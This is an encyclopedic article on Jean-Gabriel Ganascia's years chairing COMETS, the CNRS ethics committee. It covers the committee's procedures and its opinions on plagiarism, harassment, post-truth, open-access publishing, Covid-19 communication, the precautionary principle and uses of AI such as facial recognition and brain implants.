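# Jean-Gabriel Ganascia as chair of the CNRS ethics committee (COMETS), 2016–2021

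## What COMETS does and why a computer scientist came to chair it

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia is a French computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence. From September 2016 to 2021 he chaired COMETS, the ethics committee of the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), France's public research organisation for all disciplines. COMETS gives public advice on research ethics. Under Ganascia it produced nine numbered opinions (*avis*), on subjects from plagiarism to scientific communication during the Covid-19 pandemic. During these years he also wrote about AI in his own name and sat on other ethics bodies.

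### How the committee works

The CNRS created COMETS in 1994. The committee describes itself as a think tank, an independent advisory body that reports to the CNRS board. The board appoints a chair and twelve members, with parity between women and men, and draws them from a range of disciplines. Ganascia's twelve colleagues were two physicists, a biophysicist, a geophysicist, a chemist, an immunologist, a mathematician who also worked in computer science, an economist, an anthropologist, a scholar of comparative literature and two lawyers. An observer from the CCNE, the national ethics committee for life sciences and health, attended as a permanent guest.

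The CNRS board, its scientific board and its president can put questions to COMETS. The committee can also take up a subject on its own initiative, as it did for at least four of its nine opinions under Ganascia (nos. 34, 36, 37 and 38).

The first of them, *Réflexion éthique sur le plagiat dans la recherche scientifique* (2017), illustrates the procedure. Six members formed a working group, with the physicist Michèle Leduc as rapporteur, responsible for the drafting. The group consulted thirteen outsiders, including a philosopher, several lawyers, an astrophysicist and the biologist Pierre Corvol, who had written a national report on research integrity the year before. The finished text follows a fixed order, starting with the reason for taking up the subject, then the analysis and the recommendations. The committee approved it in plenary session on 27 June 2017.

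The plenary debates drafts and can require changes before approving them. On 8 November 2019, it discussed a draft on scientific publishing that had taken months to prepare. After a long debate, it approved the draft subject to changes and additions (COMETS, 2019). The final text dates from January 2020. For urgent matters, the committee can issue a short declaration of principle after a plenary discussion.

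### Three kinds of ethics body

COMETS does not approve experiments before they start, although that is what "ethics committee" suggests to most researchers. Ganascia was careful to make this clear two months after his appointment, when Froidevaux (2016) interviewed him for the bulletin of the French computing society in *L'éthique au CNRS, à l'heure du numérique*. In the interview, he divided the field into three parts.

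Operational ethics committees review projects. English speakers usually know them as institutional review boards. Ganascia traced them to the National Institutes of Health in the United States, which wanted the projects it paid for to meet certain ethical standards but left the checking to the institutions that housed the laboratories. If a laboratory at INSERM, the French medical research institute, takes American money, INSERM must therefore run a committee with transparent procedures. European funders work on a similar principle. Once they have ranked the proposals, ethics reviewers look for problems with human or animal experiments, the environment or personal data, and may require a team to appoint an ethics adviser or go before its own institution's committee. In 2016, Ganascia said, the CNRS had begun to think about creating such committees and should get there soon. (It was not starting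 from nothing: the membership lists of COMETS show an observer from an operational committee for the life sciences as early as the 1994–1997 term.)

Separate officers handle allegations of misconduct, such as fraud or plagiarism. French law requires public institutions to have an officer or office for breaches of professional rules, and in research bodies this mainly means breaches of research integrity, the rules that keep research reliable and honest.

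COMETS reflects on general ethical questions and does not decide individual cases. A psychologist who wants to test volunteers needs an operational committee, and a doctoral student whose supervisor has published her results as his own needs an integrity officer. COMETS can examine what plagiarism is, why it is wrong and what institutions should do about it. It is also responsible for making research staff aware of such questions. It stays out of scientific controversies.

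COMETS cannot make anyone follow its advice. Ganascia told Froidevaux that its force is purely moral and comes only from the arguments it sets out. That makes its influence hard to trace. In *How CNRS can respond to scientific integrity violations* (2016), for instance, COMETS suggested that the CNRS appoint an integrity officer and create a single, visible point of entry for allegations of fraud. The CNRS now has such an officer. But the measures that followed Corvol's report of the same year included an integrity officer for every French university and research institute, so nobody can credit the change to COMETS alone.

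Froidevaux asked him whether committees, reports and recommendations have any real effect on research. Ganascia said yes, citing consent forms for human subjects, strict rules on animal experiments and the ethics reviewers in Brussels. These are fair examples of ethics changing laboratory practice, but they come almost entirely from funders' rules and operational committees, so they show little about what a committee like his own can achieve.

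### How Ganascia came to the chair

Ganascia had been a professor of computer science at Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris since 1988. According to his CNRS profile, he led a team there on cognitive agents and machine learning, and his research covered text mining, the digital study of literature and "computational ethics". By 2016 he had been interested in computational ethics for about ten years. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether to judge an act by its consequences or by its conformity to rules, and rule-based ethics has difficulty when two rules conflict, as when telling the truth would help a murderer. Ganascia saw this as a familiar problem in AI, where programs must handle contradictory rules. He modelled ethical systems using the logics AI researchers apply to that problem, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion.

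Ganascia became interested in the ethics of computing after he accepted an invitation to speak at a 2002 conference on the ethics of science at the new library of Alexandria. He cheerfully admitted that he accepted more for the trip than for the subject. At the time, he believed that ethical problems concerned biologists, doctors, chemists and nuclear physicists, while computer scientists worked for the good of all. Preparing the talk changed his mind. His other motive was irritation at the "false fears" that he thought computer scientists such as Hans Moravec and Hugo de Garis were stirring up with extravagant statements. He then co-wrote a report on the ethics of research in information technology, which COMETS validated in 2009, and later joined CERNA, the commission on research ethics in digital science.

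Ganascia joined COMETS during the 2012–2016 term. Leduc chaired the committee from 2011 to 2016, according to the CNRS guide to research integrity (Letellier, 2017). Ganascia said that when Leduc was looking for a successor, she approached him *as a computer scientist*, having noticed that many current ethical questions, both in society and in the research professions, came from developments in computing. He listed data sharing, mass data, cryptography and blockchain, open access to publications, citizen science, and websites such as PubPeer and Retraction Watch, where researchers discuss and track faulty papers.

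This is Ganascia's account, addressed to computer scientists, but the committee's work under Leduc supports it. The committee was already addressing the computing questions before a computer scientist chaired it. The opinions listed in a 2023 COMETS fact sheet include texts from Leduc's years on open access (2012), sharing scientific data (2015), citizen science (2015) and the discussion of publications through social networks and the media (2016).

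### What he wanted to do

When asked about his plans in November 2016, Ganascia first said that the committee's direction was not settled, because it would depend on the wishes of all the members. He then listed what he personally hoped to do.

He wanted the committee to look beyond research integrity and the way laboratories work. He said those questions were important, but the previous committee had covered them thoroughly. It had issued opinions on misconduct, evaluation and the idea of excellence, played a large part in the national charter on research ethics, and produced a practical guide. He proposed to turn to freedom and responsibility. Researchers depended more and more on grants for specific projects, and he asked whether they were still free to choose what they studied or had to simply answer the demands of those in power or of citizens. He also asked whether some research would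 have consequences for humanity too dangerous for anyone to pursue it. The two questions are in tension, since somebody would have to set the limits on what scientists may study.

He also wanted to discuss what project funding is for and how to preserve heritage and collective memory as digital records multiply. Other topics he named were current work in synthetic biology, climate science and computing. His computing examples were the processing and use of mass data, cryptography and blockchain, and autonomous vehicles.

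### The nine opinions

The committee approved opinion no. 33, on breaches of integrity, in June 2016, when Leduc was chair and Ganascia was an ordinary member. Opinions no. 34 to no. 42 date from Ganascia's term as chair. The dates and titles below come from COMETS's announcements and, for the last three opinions, from its later documents.

| No. | Approval | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 27 June 2017 | Ethical reflection on plagiarism in scientific research |
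| 35 | 1 February 2018 | Freedoms and responsibilities in academic research |
| 36 | 5 March 2018 | Sexual harassment in the laboratory |
| 37 | 12 April 2018 | What new responsibilities do researchers have at this time of debate over post-truth? |
| 38 | 18 October 2018 | Research: a global right |
| 39 | 8 April 2019 | Interests and conflicts of interest in public research |
| 40 | 8 November 2019, subject to changes | Publications in the age of open science |
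| 41 | 2021 | Science, risks and the precautionary principle |
| 42 | 2021 | Scientific communication in a health crisis |

The term opened with the kind of subject Ganascia had hoped to leave behind. In its opinion on plagiarism, the committee qualified the usual practice of classing plagiarism with fabrication and falsification. Invented data corrupt knowledge and can do harm in medicine or public policy, whereas copying a result wrongs the person who produced it and deceives colleagues. French courts can punish plagiarism only as infringement of an author's rights. The penalties can reach three years in prison and a fine of €300,000, but the law protects only the form of a work, so there is no legal remedy for the theft of an idea. COMETS therefore put the responsibility on research institutions, asked them to harmonise their sanctions, and advised researchers to publish outlines of their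 projects early to protect against theft.

The harassment opinion came out of the wave of public testimony that began in late 2017. According to COMETS's *Le harcèlement sexuel dans les laboratoires* (2018), three or four cases a year were reported at the CNRS. Of seven cases the CNRS had investigated since 2011, four had so far led to sanctions. The committee thought the real number of cases was probably higher, because a doctoral student risks so much by complaining about a supervisor. It recommended confidential listening units outside the chain of command. It also recommended changing the civil-service rules that allowed the accused to bring a lawyer to a disciplinary hearing but didn't allow the victim, formally only a witness, to bring anyone.

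Opinion 38 extended the argument about academic freedom to researchers in danger. COMETS's *Research* (2018) lists ideological and religious bans, armed conflict, and pressure from lobbies, even in democracies, as threats, and holds that research institutions, especially the CNRS, have a part to play in protecting colleagues abroad. Opinion 39 took up conflicts of interest. In 2016 the committee had already counted failure to disclose them as a breach of integrity. Ganascia had told Froidevaux that expert advice biased by such an interest can harm the whole of society.

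The committee covered only some of the subjects on the 2016 wish list. It issued an opinion on freedom and responsibility, no. 35, within eighteen months, and returned to dangerous research in no. 41. But it never devoted an opinion to autonomous vehicles, cryptography and blockchain, mass data, synthetic biology, climate science, digital memory or project funding. Lack of a request from the CNRS cannot explain these gaps, because the committee was free to choose its own subjects and regularly did so. Perhaps the other members had different priorities, or perhaps a committee for all disciplines was better suited to questions every researcher faces than to questions about particular technologies. In April 2023, under Ganascia's successor, the lawyer Christine Noiville, the committee did list robots among its work in progress.

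### Whose opinions they were

Opinions nos. 34 to 42 seem to be the committee's work rather than Ganascia's collected views on science, judging by who drafted them. Leduc, who stayed on as a member after giving up the chair, was rapporteur for the opinions on plagiarism and harassment, and co-rapporteur with the anthropologist Antoinette Molinié for the one on publishing. The first two list Ganascia only as one of six people in the working group.

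Library records support this too. The entry for *Libertés et responsabilités dans la recherche académique*, the opinion closest to his own programme, lists nine authors, Leduc, Letellier and colleagues (2018), with Ganascia last. His position proves little by itself, since the senior author is listed last in many sciences. The entry for the English version of *Research: a global right* in the French open archive HAL lists the committee first, followed by Askenazy, Debré and colleagues (2018).

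A COMETS opinion is evidence of what the committee's thirteen members, most of them from outside computing, were prepared to publish together. As chair, Ganascia could propose subjects and steer discussion, and he belonged to the plenary that approved each text. But his interviews and the texts he signed alone are better evidence of what he himself thought about AI.

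## Opinions on truth and publication online, from post-truth to Covid-19

Three of the nine opinions (nos. 37, 40 and 42) concern how research reaches people now that anyone can publish anything online. The committee finished the first two before the pandemic. In January 2020, weeks before Covid-19 put its view to the test, the committee was broadly hopeful about open publication, which it expected to bring errors to light faster.

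### Post-truth

COMETS opened opinion no. 37, of April 2018, by grouping "post-truth" with "alternative truth" and "fake news", all loose terms. Ganascia spoke on the subject in February 2019 at a Paris conference run by the Fondation Maison des sciences de l'Homme, a social science foundation. In the programme, *Post-vérité et infox*, the organisers use "post-truth" to describe a public life in which people accept lies and no longer separate them from reality. They distinguish it from conspiracy thinking, whose adherents seek a truth they think someone has hidden.

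Ganascia probably had a larger hand in this opinion than in most. The archive record for Leichter-Flack, Ganascia and colleagues (2018), *What new responsibilities do researchers have at this time of debate*, puts the committee first, then the literary scholar Frédérique Leichter-Flack, then Ganascia. The other five names follow in alphabetical order, which suggests that the two at the front did the drafting. His 2019 talk also had almost the same title as the opinion, which COMETS (2023) lists in French as *Vérité à l'heure de la post-vérité : quelles postures pour les chercheurs ?*

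In the abstract of the talk, Ganascia promised to report the committee's reflections, so the abstract is a fair guide to the problem the committee was working on, though the wording is his. He began by saying that scientists hold knowledge that matters for running the world and have a duty to share it with as many people as possible. But he said their opponents order them to doubt, arguing that a scientist must distrust whatever looks obvious, and then contradict them with unfounded theories.

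This is awkward because the opponents are borrowing a real rule of scientific method. A climatologist who replies "trust me, I'm the expert" sounds dogmatic, but one who welcomes every objection makes a baseless theory look like a serious rival. Ganascia thought appeals to authority no longer worked because society has stopped accepting them. Yet he wanted scientists to keep welcoming controversy, because research cannot do without it. He therefore asked how they could refute people without relying on authority or rejecting controversy. His approach drew on "sousveillance", or watching from below, as when citizens film the police. He wanted to extend the idea to social life as a whole.

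Researchers from the committee also met at the National Assembly to discuss how to respond to false information, according to *Fake news* in Le Quotidien du Médecin.

### Who pays for open publication

By 2019 European funders and French institutions were starting to require immediate free access to publicly funded research. The best-known scheme was Plan S, which eleven European funding agencies launched in September 2018. COMETS's *Les publications à l'heure de la science ouverte* (2019) reaffirmed the committee's support for open access but called for a critical look at who would pay for it. It covered only journal articles, not books, data or computer code.

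Under the traditional system, authors usually pay nothing to publish and libraries pay for subscriptions. Many open-access journals are free to read and instead charge the author's side a fee for each article, known as an article processing charge. The committee put the average fee at €3,800 in a major open-access journal, with some fees reaching €5,000 or more. "Hybrid" journals keep their subscriptions and also sell open access to individual authors, for up to €3,000 at some prestigious titles, so a research organisation can pay the same publisher twice.

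The committee objected first to how scientific publishing is financed. Taxpayers fund the research, researchers give the publisher their article for free, and other researchers review it without pay. When the publisher then charges a fee, scientists go from being its authors to its customers. The committee cited a 2016 EPRIST study that found the six largest publishers took 65% of the profits in scientific publishing, with operating margins above 36%.

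It also feared a "winner takes all" dynamic among researchers. A team with a large grant can use it to pay the fees, while a team without one must pay them from its basic budget. The better-funded team publishes more open-access papers, which improves its chance of winning the next grant. Researchers in poorer countries are even worse off and may turn to cheap, unreliable journals.

Per-article fees also explain why "predatory" journals exist. A publisher paid for each accepted paper earns more by accepting more papers, whether or not anybody reads them. Predatory journals do this with little or no real review, and some list well-known scientists as editors without asking them. The committee counted about 10,000 such journals in 2017, from more than a thousand potentially predatory publishers. It admitted that journals fall on a continuum from good to fraudulent, and it advised researchers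 to check an international directory of sound open-access titles.

None of this is an argument against open access itself, and the committee noted that many open journals charge authors nothing because patrons or associations cover the costs. But it called a system without any author fees a utopia in a market economy, since somebody has to pay for editorial work. It therefore preferred that researchers publish in journals as before and then deposit the accepted manuscript in HAL, the free online archive that the CNRS created in 2001. By law, publishers can delay free access for no more than six months, or twelve in the humanities and social sciences. Authors pay nothing and peer review stays in place. The weakness is that the archive depends on journals to organise the review, and libraries still have to pay for subscription journals.

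The committee viewed preprints, the versions of papers that researchers post before peer review, more favourably than many scientists in the humanities did. Colleagues can correct a preprint before it appears in a journal, and the posting date protects the author's claim to an idea. Critics feared plagiarism and a flood of poor work, but the committee answered that both are rare in disciplines that use preprints heavily, such as physics. It did warn that preprints can contain false results and that journalists are always looking for discoveries, so the difference between a preprint and a reviewed article must be made clear to the media. It suggested a label to identify the version that reviewers had approved.

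The opinion also covers how institutions judge researchers. The committee considered a journal's impact factor, which reflects how often its articles are cited on average, a misleading guide to the quality of any one article. It recommended the principles of DORA, an international declaration that asks institutions to stop using such scores to evaluate individuals. It also wanted evaluation to preserve a variety of publishing outlets. The CNRS already had some leverage because it assessed its researchers on the publications they had listed in HAL. The committee also recommended supporting publishing ventures run by researchers, connecting HAL better with foreign archives, and using Creative Commons licences, which let authors set the terms on which others may reuse their work.

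Ten days after the plenary of 8 November 2019, the CNRS published its own roadmap for open science. The committee added a note to its opinion, welcoming the agreement between its recommendations and the main lines of the CNRS strategy. This agreement can't show that the committee influenced the roadmap, because an organisation the size of the CNRS does not write one in ten days, and both texts followed the national open science plan of July 2018 and a CNRS white paper of 2016. ENRIO, the European network of research integrity offices, published an English summary of the opinion on its site. *COMETS opinion paper* stresses the gains for integrity, such as clear dating of results and quick detection of errors.

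### The joint message of 2020

COMETS first responded to the pandemic with *Research in times of health crisis* (2020), a short message it wrote with the CNRS integrity office. The two bodies described three competing demands on researchers, who had to find treatments quickly while respecting patients, answer the public's questions without exaggerating, and keep to the methods that make results reliable. They concluded that urgency did not justify abandoning any of these.

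They quoted Emmanuel Hirsch, a professor of medical ethics, who had written on 27 March 2020 that there is a moral duty to test treatments rigorously. Hirsch extended this duty to "compassionate use", saying that doctors who give an unapproved drug outside a trial should still collect and share the data.

COMETS and the integrity office did not name a drug or a scientist, though French readers could easily have identified both. They still saw grounds for optimism because researchers around the world were sharing data and preprints allowed immediate criticism of new work. They were applying the argument of the opinion on publishing to an emergency. The national evaluation agency, Hcéres, relayed the message on its website in *Research integrity*. In May, Ganascia took up the same question under his own name in *Research Ethics in a Health Crisis*.

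### Covid-19 and "scientific populism"

Opinion no. 42, which COMETS published in September 2021, is much blunter. The committee praised the speed of international research, the sharing of data and the work of science journalists. It then criticised the "irresponsible behaviour" of certain researchers, whom it named this time.

One case was the Surgisphere affair, in which *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* each withdrew a study because of faulty underlying data, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported in its account of the opinion. The *Lancet* paper had cast doubt on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors were giving to Covid-19 patients.

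The other case, on the opposite side of the same dispute, was that of Didier Raoult, a microbiologist in Marseille who promoted hydroxychloroquine on the basis of a preliminary study by his team. A journal published the study 24 hours after receiving it, and the journal's editor-in-chief was one of the study's authors. According to the Quebec news site Pieuvre, the committee also pointed out that the editor or other researchers from the same team had co-signed almost 40% of the journal's articles. The committee worried that such weak evidence had won so much public support, and judged that nobody had been able to undo the effects. It also noted that Raoult had filed a complaint against two scientists who questioned the work, and regretted that politicians such as Philippe Douste-Blazy had launched a petition for access to the drug.

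These examples fit badly with the earlier opinion's warning about preprints. All three studies appeared in peer-reviewed journals, two of them among the most prestigious in medicine, so a label for reviewed work would have marked every one as sound. The Surgisphere affair gives some support to the committee's optimism, since outside criticism led *The Lancet* to retract its paper within two weeks. In 2021 the committee went further than a label and wanted researchers to make their data accessible, journals to publish reviewers' comments, and evaluators to disregard articles in predatory journals.

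To explain Raoult's following, the committee proposed the term "scientific populism". A political populist claims to speak for a consensus that no vote has established. A scientific populist relies on an opinion that does not represent the scientific community. Both offer the illusion of a short cut, in the second case to knowledge that has not passed through the bodies that validate scientific facts. The committee saw several signs of this in the support for Raoult:

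- distrust of experts who had no immediate answers
- a preference for simple and reassuring solutions
- defiance of elites who supposedly knew nothing of conditions on the ground
- resentment of Paris in the regions
- rejection of scientists who seemed too close to the government they advised
- fascination with a strong personality who defied the academic world

Most of this describes Raoult's supporters, not his conduct as a scientist. Part of the definition is also too broad, because a dissenter who turns out to be right does not represent academic opinion either, at least at first. Such a dissenter differs from a populist in being willing to test the claim properly, so the definition has to depend mainly on whether someone bypasses validation. That criterion only works if validation is sound, and the Surgisphere papers showed that it sometimes is not.

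Two months later, the biologist Jacques Testart attacked the opinion on different grounds. In *La recherche entre guerres sanitaires et décroiscience*, Testart (2021) quoted the committee's view that the crisis called for a higher level of scientific culture among citizens and political decision-makers. Testart took this to mean that the CNRS blamed the scientists' blunders on an ignorant public, and wanted to assist citizens without involving them in decisions. Testart proposed instead a group of independent citizens, drawn by lot, with time, access to documents and the right to question experts. The group would sort true from false and report daily through the media.

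Testart's reading is unfair to the opinion as a whole. The committee criticised researchers first, and also blamed large broadcasters for turning science into a show and giving a platform to dubious claims. But Testart is right about the direction of the remedies, because citizens mostly receive information in the recommendations that the press reported. The committee asked scientists to explain themselves better, journalists and researchers to learn about each other's work, and politicians to get better training in scientific reasoning.

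The committee advised researchers speaking in public to make clear whether they spoke as specialists, as representatives of an institution or as committed citizens. They should also separate validated knowledge from working hypotheses and give the margins of uncertainty. The committee wanted the research world to adopt a strategy against disinformation, but it was wary of a proposed "house of science and the media", provided for in a recent research law, because lobbies might put pressure on it or standardise its output.

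The text can be criticised for coming late. Pieuvre noted that the committee wrote it between June and August 2021, some 18 months into controversies during which people had often called for such an intervention. The committee had responded quickly with its 2020 message, but it did not openly criticise named people until 2021, perhaps because COMETS stays out of scientific controversies. By 2021 it could use Raoult's study as an example of bad communication without having to settle whether the drug worked, but by its own account the damage was already beyond repair.

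The committee also admitted that it had written "under the effect of the emotion caused by this crisis", which is odd in a text that appeared so long after the events. That emotion may help explain why one man takes up so much of an opinion about scientific communication in general.

On 27 September 2021, the scientific council of the CNRS's biology institute adopted a recommendation, *Communication COMETS*, asking CNRS management to send the opinion to every laboratory director and stress its importance (Conseil scientifique de l'INSB, 2021). All 21 voters were in favour. The council addressed the request to the head of the CNRS and copied Ganascia and the chairs of the other institutes' councils. The vote is good evidence of approval among biologists, but it doesn't show how management responded.

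### From the Covid-19 opinion to a CNRS guide

The committee returned to public speech after Ganascia's term with opinion no. 44, *Freedom and Responsibility*, which it approved on 23 June 2023. The rapporteurs were Virginie Courtier and Eric Guilyardi. Ganascia was not in the working group, and only one of its seven members, Gilles Adda, had also worked on the opinion about publishing.

The subject had shifted from misinformation to advocacy, which the committee defined as researchers using their scientific standing to take a public position on a moral, political or social issue. In a 2022 survey of 2,100 CNRS researchers, 53% preferred scientists to speak about their field without giving their opinions, while 36% thought it natural for them to express their views like other citizens. COMETS found advocacy compatible with good research. It argued that no scientist is free of values, so researchers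 should state theirs openly and rely on rigorous methods and criticism from colleagues to protect their results.

In its 2023 opinion, the committee also held that a researcher who prefers to stay silent breaches no duty. The duty to inform in Ganascia's 2019 abstract concerned making results known, whereas the 2023 opinion is about taking sides, so it does not retreat from that duty. The committee expressly left popular science and the refutation of fake news outside the opinion's main scope.

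The committee cited opinion no. 42 by number in two passages, neither of which mentions the opinion on post-truth. One is a passing reference to excesses during the pandemic. In the other, more important passage, COMETS repeated, "in the wake of" opinion no. 42, that researchers must tell their audience in whose name they are speaking, what their expertise is and how certain their findings are. It added that they should disclose their interests and values. COMETS then asked the CNRS to turn these rules into a practical guide, and advised it neither to encourage advocacy nor to police it.

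The CNRS (2025) published a guide to public expression in June 2025 and said it was based on opinion no. 44 and a staff survey from March 2024. Of the 28,000 scientists invited to take the survey, 5,868 replied. Four in five respondents considered the subject a priority for the CNRS, and half said they never spoke in public. The guide covers all public expression, including plain accounts of research results, and has chapters on interviews and online harassment. Under its "golden rules", scientists should say whether they are speaking as specialists, for their institution or as citizens, separate facts from personal judgements, and indicate whether their view is a minority one in the field.

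The first of these rules is very close to the advice of 2021, and documents link the two. The committee cited no. 42 in no. 44, and the CNRS based its guide partly on no. 44. Still, the rule is common in professional ethics, and the CNRS might well have adopted it anyway. Its list of useful documents for scientists contains opinion no. 44 and two ethics charters, but not the earlier opinions, no. 37 and no. 42.

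## Opinions on free research, precaution and the risks of AI

The committee addressed the two questions Ganascia had raised in 2016, on researchers' freedom and dangerous research, in opinions no. 35 (February 2018) and no. 41 (March 2021). The members described their concerns about artificial intelligence in a short section of no. 41.

### The freedom to choose a subject

UNESCO was revising a 1974 recommendation on the status of scientific researchers, and COMETS thought research had changed enough since then to be re-examined. Public funders in France and Europe now tend to choose a scientific challenge and fund projects that address it. *Freedoms and responsibilities in academic research* (2018), the English summary of COMETS's opinion no. 35, defends researchers' freedom to choose their own subjects against this system. The committee regarded fundamental research as the main source of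 new knowledge and of discoveries that later find uses. It thought researchers had too little of the time and alertness that such work requires. It also objected to governments using research for diplomacy and imposing subjects that scientists don't consider priorities.

*Science, risques et principe de précaution* (2021), the text of COMETS's opinion no. 41, describes the case of Bruno Canard, a CNRS researcher in Marseille whose work from 2004 greatly advanced the understanding of how RNA viruses reproduce. From 2006 his team's funding fell sharply because funders had moved on to other subjects. The committee believed that decisions of this kind had slowed the search for a Covid-19 treatment. Nobody can check that, but the case shows how freedom and caution can go together. Letting researchers follow their own judgement is a kind of insurance, because funders cannot tell which unfashionable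 subject a society will need in fifteen years.

Freedom and caution can also conflict. In opinion no. 35, the committee held that researchers must not only work honestly and avoid harm but also help preserve the environment and common public goods. A chemist who freely chooses to study a new pesticide must therefore also consider its effect on rivers. In a 2023 leaflet, COMETS listed what is apparently opinion no. 35 under a title that includes the precautionary principle, the subject of opinion no. 41.

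### Prevention and precaution

The committee took up that subject on its own initiative. Didier Gourier and Michèle Leduc were the rapporteurs, and Ganascia was one of the working group's twelve members. COMETS first distinguished two ways of dealing with a dangerous technology.

Prevention applies to a risk that scientists have confirmed, even if some details remain uncertain, and public authorities must then act. Precaution applies to a risk that scientists can foresee but nobody has yet observed. COMETS calls such risks "counterfactual" in its official English summary, *Science, Risk and the Precautionary Principle* (2021). Under precaution, uncertainty is no excuse for delay, but the authorities have no formal obligation to take a decision.

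The committee's example of precaution is the Danish mink cull of autumn 2020. Some farmed mink carried a mutated form of the Covid-19 virus, which had already infected twelve people. Nobody knew whether the mutation would make a future vaccine less effective, but the agriculture minister ordered millions of mink slaughtered in case it did.

The line between prevention and precaution is often blurred. When France banned hydraulic fracturing for shale gas in 2011, politicians constantly invoked precaution, although the environmental risks were already known and only their size was uncertain. The distinction matters because only prevention brings a duty to act. The committee accused industrial lobbies of exploiting this by presenting established dangers as only suspected. The first warnings about asbestos in France came in 1906, but the country didn't ban it until 1997, after decades of poorly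 supported claims that small doses did little harm.

The committee traced the idea of precaution to the German philosopher Hans Jonas. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that technology had made humans so powerful that they needed a new kind of responsibility that extended into the distant future. He recommended a "heuristic of fear", which means taking threats to future humanity seriously before anyone can measure them. In the passage the committee quotes, this responsibility would forbid any action that might endanger future generations' existence or quality of life.

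French law is much milder than Jonas's rule, which could stop a technology altogether. A 1995 law called for effective and proportionate measures at an economically acceptable cost. The Environment Charter, part of the constitution since 2005, mostly requires public authorities to assess the risk and adopt provisional, proportionate measures. The committee recognised that a limit on cost conflicts somewhat with the precautionary principle, since what counts as acceptable depends on the government of the day and on pressure from industry. It still treated acceptable cost as part of the current definition, although the Charter article it quotes has no such condition.

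### Too much precaution, and too little

Nobody can prove that a new product will never do harm. Anyone who demanded such proof would have to reject every new medicine, which the committee called absurd. It also mentioned the people who took CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to court in Hawaii because they feared its collider would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

Its other examples of excess are closer to ordinary politics. Some French towns pushed mobile phone masts to the edge of their territory, even though the national health safety agency had reviewed more than a thousand studies and found the risk low. In 2000 the media reported abnormal radioactivity on the beaches of the Camargue, and some people suspected a nearby nuclear site of dumping waste. This immediately hurt tourism and rice growers. The radiation came from a natural mineral in the sand that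 geologists had described in 1955, and it was a quarter of what passengers receive on a flight from Paris to San Francisco.

The committee cited as a legitimate use of the principle REACH, the European rules on chemicals, which potentially cover 60,000 substances. It also cited *Late lessons from early warnings*, a study for the European Environment Agency. According to the committee, *Late lessons* examined 88 supposed false alarms and found that only four were really false, including the one that led to the vaccination of 50 million Americans in 1976 against a flu that never became a pandemic. (The committee put the number of remaining cases at 78, but it should be 84.) In a separate set of 14 cases, 12 were warnings that authorities had wrongly ignored. The small number of false alarms is the more telling result, because a study with that title was likely to find ignored warnings.

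On balance, the committee supported the precautionary principle, concluding that precaution was under repeated attack and needed defending. Business groups and the parliamentary office for science and technology had promoted a rival "innovation principle", which the Senate kept out of French law in 2015.

### Faces, scores and brain implants

Neither the Charter nor the courts' extension of it to health covers privacy or freedom of assembly. In its section on individual liberties, the committee asked whether the precautionary principle should cover them. It wanted immediate prevention wherever a technology is certain to have devastating effects. Anyone invoking precaution would have to show that the effects are unpredictable, impossible to quantify and irreversible for future generations.

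This test is stricter than the definition the committee gave earlier in the opinion, and partly contradicts it. In its summary, the committee described the risks that call for precaution as foreseeable, but under this test they must be unpredictable. Perhaps it meant that one can foresee the kind of harm but not its course or extent. The committee didn't use the test to sort its own examples, but most of them call for prevention rather than precaution.

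The committee accepted some uses of facial recognition, such as unlocking a computer or searching camera footage after a terrorist attack at a magistrate's request. It feared mass use in public places, where a system that recognises people also reveals whom they are with. People who know this may stop meeting or demonstrating. Facial recognition needs legal limits now, but it doesn't meet the test for precaution because the harm is easy to predict and a government can switch the cameras off.

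The committee was harsher about attempts to read hidden traits from faces. It cited a Stanford team that claimed to detect sexual orientation from photographs, the identification of Uyghurs in China, and efforts to spot future delinquents among small children. It compared them to the work of Cesare Lombroso, the Italian who argued in *Criminal Man* (1876) that offenders could be recognized by their physical features. These cases also fall under prevention, because what such theories lead to is already known from the nineteenth century. The software can do harm even when it is inaccurate, since someone wrongly labeled as gay is in just as much danger in a country that punishes homosexuality.

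On social credit, the committee wrote that the Chinese state follows all citizens without their knowledge and gives each a score that rises and falls with their conduct. It called this "Orwellian" and a form of moral coercion. It cited one article in *Le Monde* for this sweeping description. If the description is right, the harm is already happening and precaution is irrelevant. The committee added that democracies were not safe from similar controls, though theirs were less open.

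The committee explicitly raised the precautionary principle over brain implants, and also over 6G mobile networks because of the energy they might consume. It welcomed implants that treat the symptoms of Parkinson's disease or might let paralysed patients communicate. It was concerned about businessmen such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who proposed to use neurotechnology to augment human thought and gain direct access to it. In 2021 the committee gave these projects very little chance of success. It still wanted to examine them under the precautionary principle, along with projects leading to transhumanism (the ambition to transform human beings through technology), because success could bring a "thought police".

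This follows from the committee's general view that even a very small risk can justify precaution if the danger is great enough. But the same reasoning would apply to the black hole in Hawaii, which the committee dismissed as fantasy. The cases differ, since physicists had good reasons to rule out the black hole, whereas companies were spending money on implants with the stated aim of reaching people's thoughts. The committee also asked only for an examination, which requires few resources. Still, the committee never explained how improbable a danger must be before one may ignore it, or why the effects of an implant would be irreversible.

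### Why the committee spared basic AI research

The committee said it feared problematic applications, not fundamental research, which it considered very generic. The same image-recognition method can be used to index a photo library or to track a dissident through a city. Banning the method would prevent both uses, while a law against mass tracking would still allow photo indexing.

That is a reasonable argument, but the committee did not apply it consistently. Near the start of the opinion, it said that basic science and its technological applications are too closely linked to separate when thinking about precaution. In the passage on Lombroso, it called for tight controls on *research* that characterises human groups without the consent of all their members. Taken literally, this would ban such research, since no scientist could ask every gay person or every Uyghur for consent. Basic AI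 research is hard to condemn because it is generic, but for the same reason others can easily turn its results to harmful ends.

The committee saw the danger of AI in what states and companies would do with it. Its opinion does not discuss AI systems that act autonomously or surpass human abilities, and it mentions transhumanism only in the remark about implants. Yet the loss of human control over such systems would fit the committee's idea of precaution better than most of its own examples, because it is uncertain, hard to quantify and possibly irreversible. Ganascia's rejection of the Singularity, the predicted moment when machines overtake humanity, may have contributed to the omission, though he was only one member of the group.

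### What it recommended

Most of the committee's eleven recommendations concern the conduct of scientists who advise governments. The committee did not ask the CNRS to restrict any particular kind of AI research. It said that scientific advisers should declare their interests, work in groups, admit uncertainty and listen to what citizens know, because residents near a factory or patients taking a drug often notice dangers first. They should also warn the authorities of a risk without waiting to be asked, and check how others present their findings. The committee recalled the seismologists who gave officials an uncertain forecast before the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy. The officials concluded that there was no risk, and the seismologists later faced years of legal proceedings.

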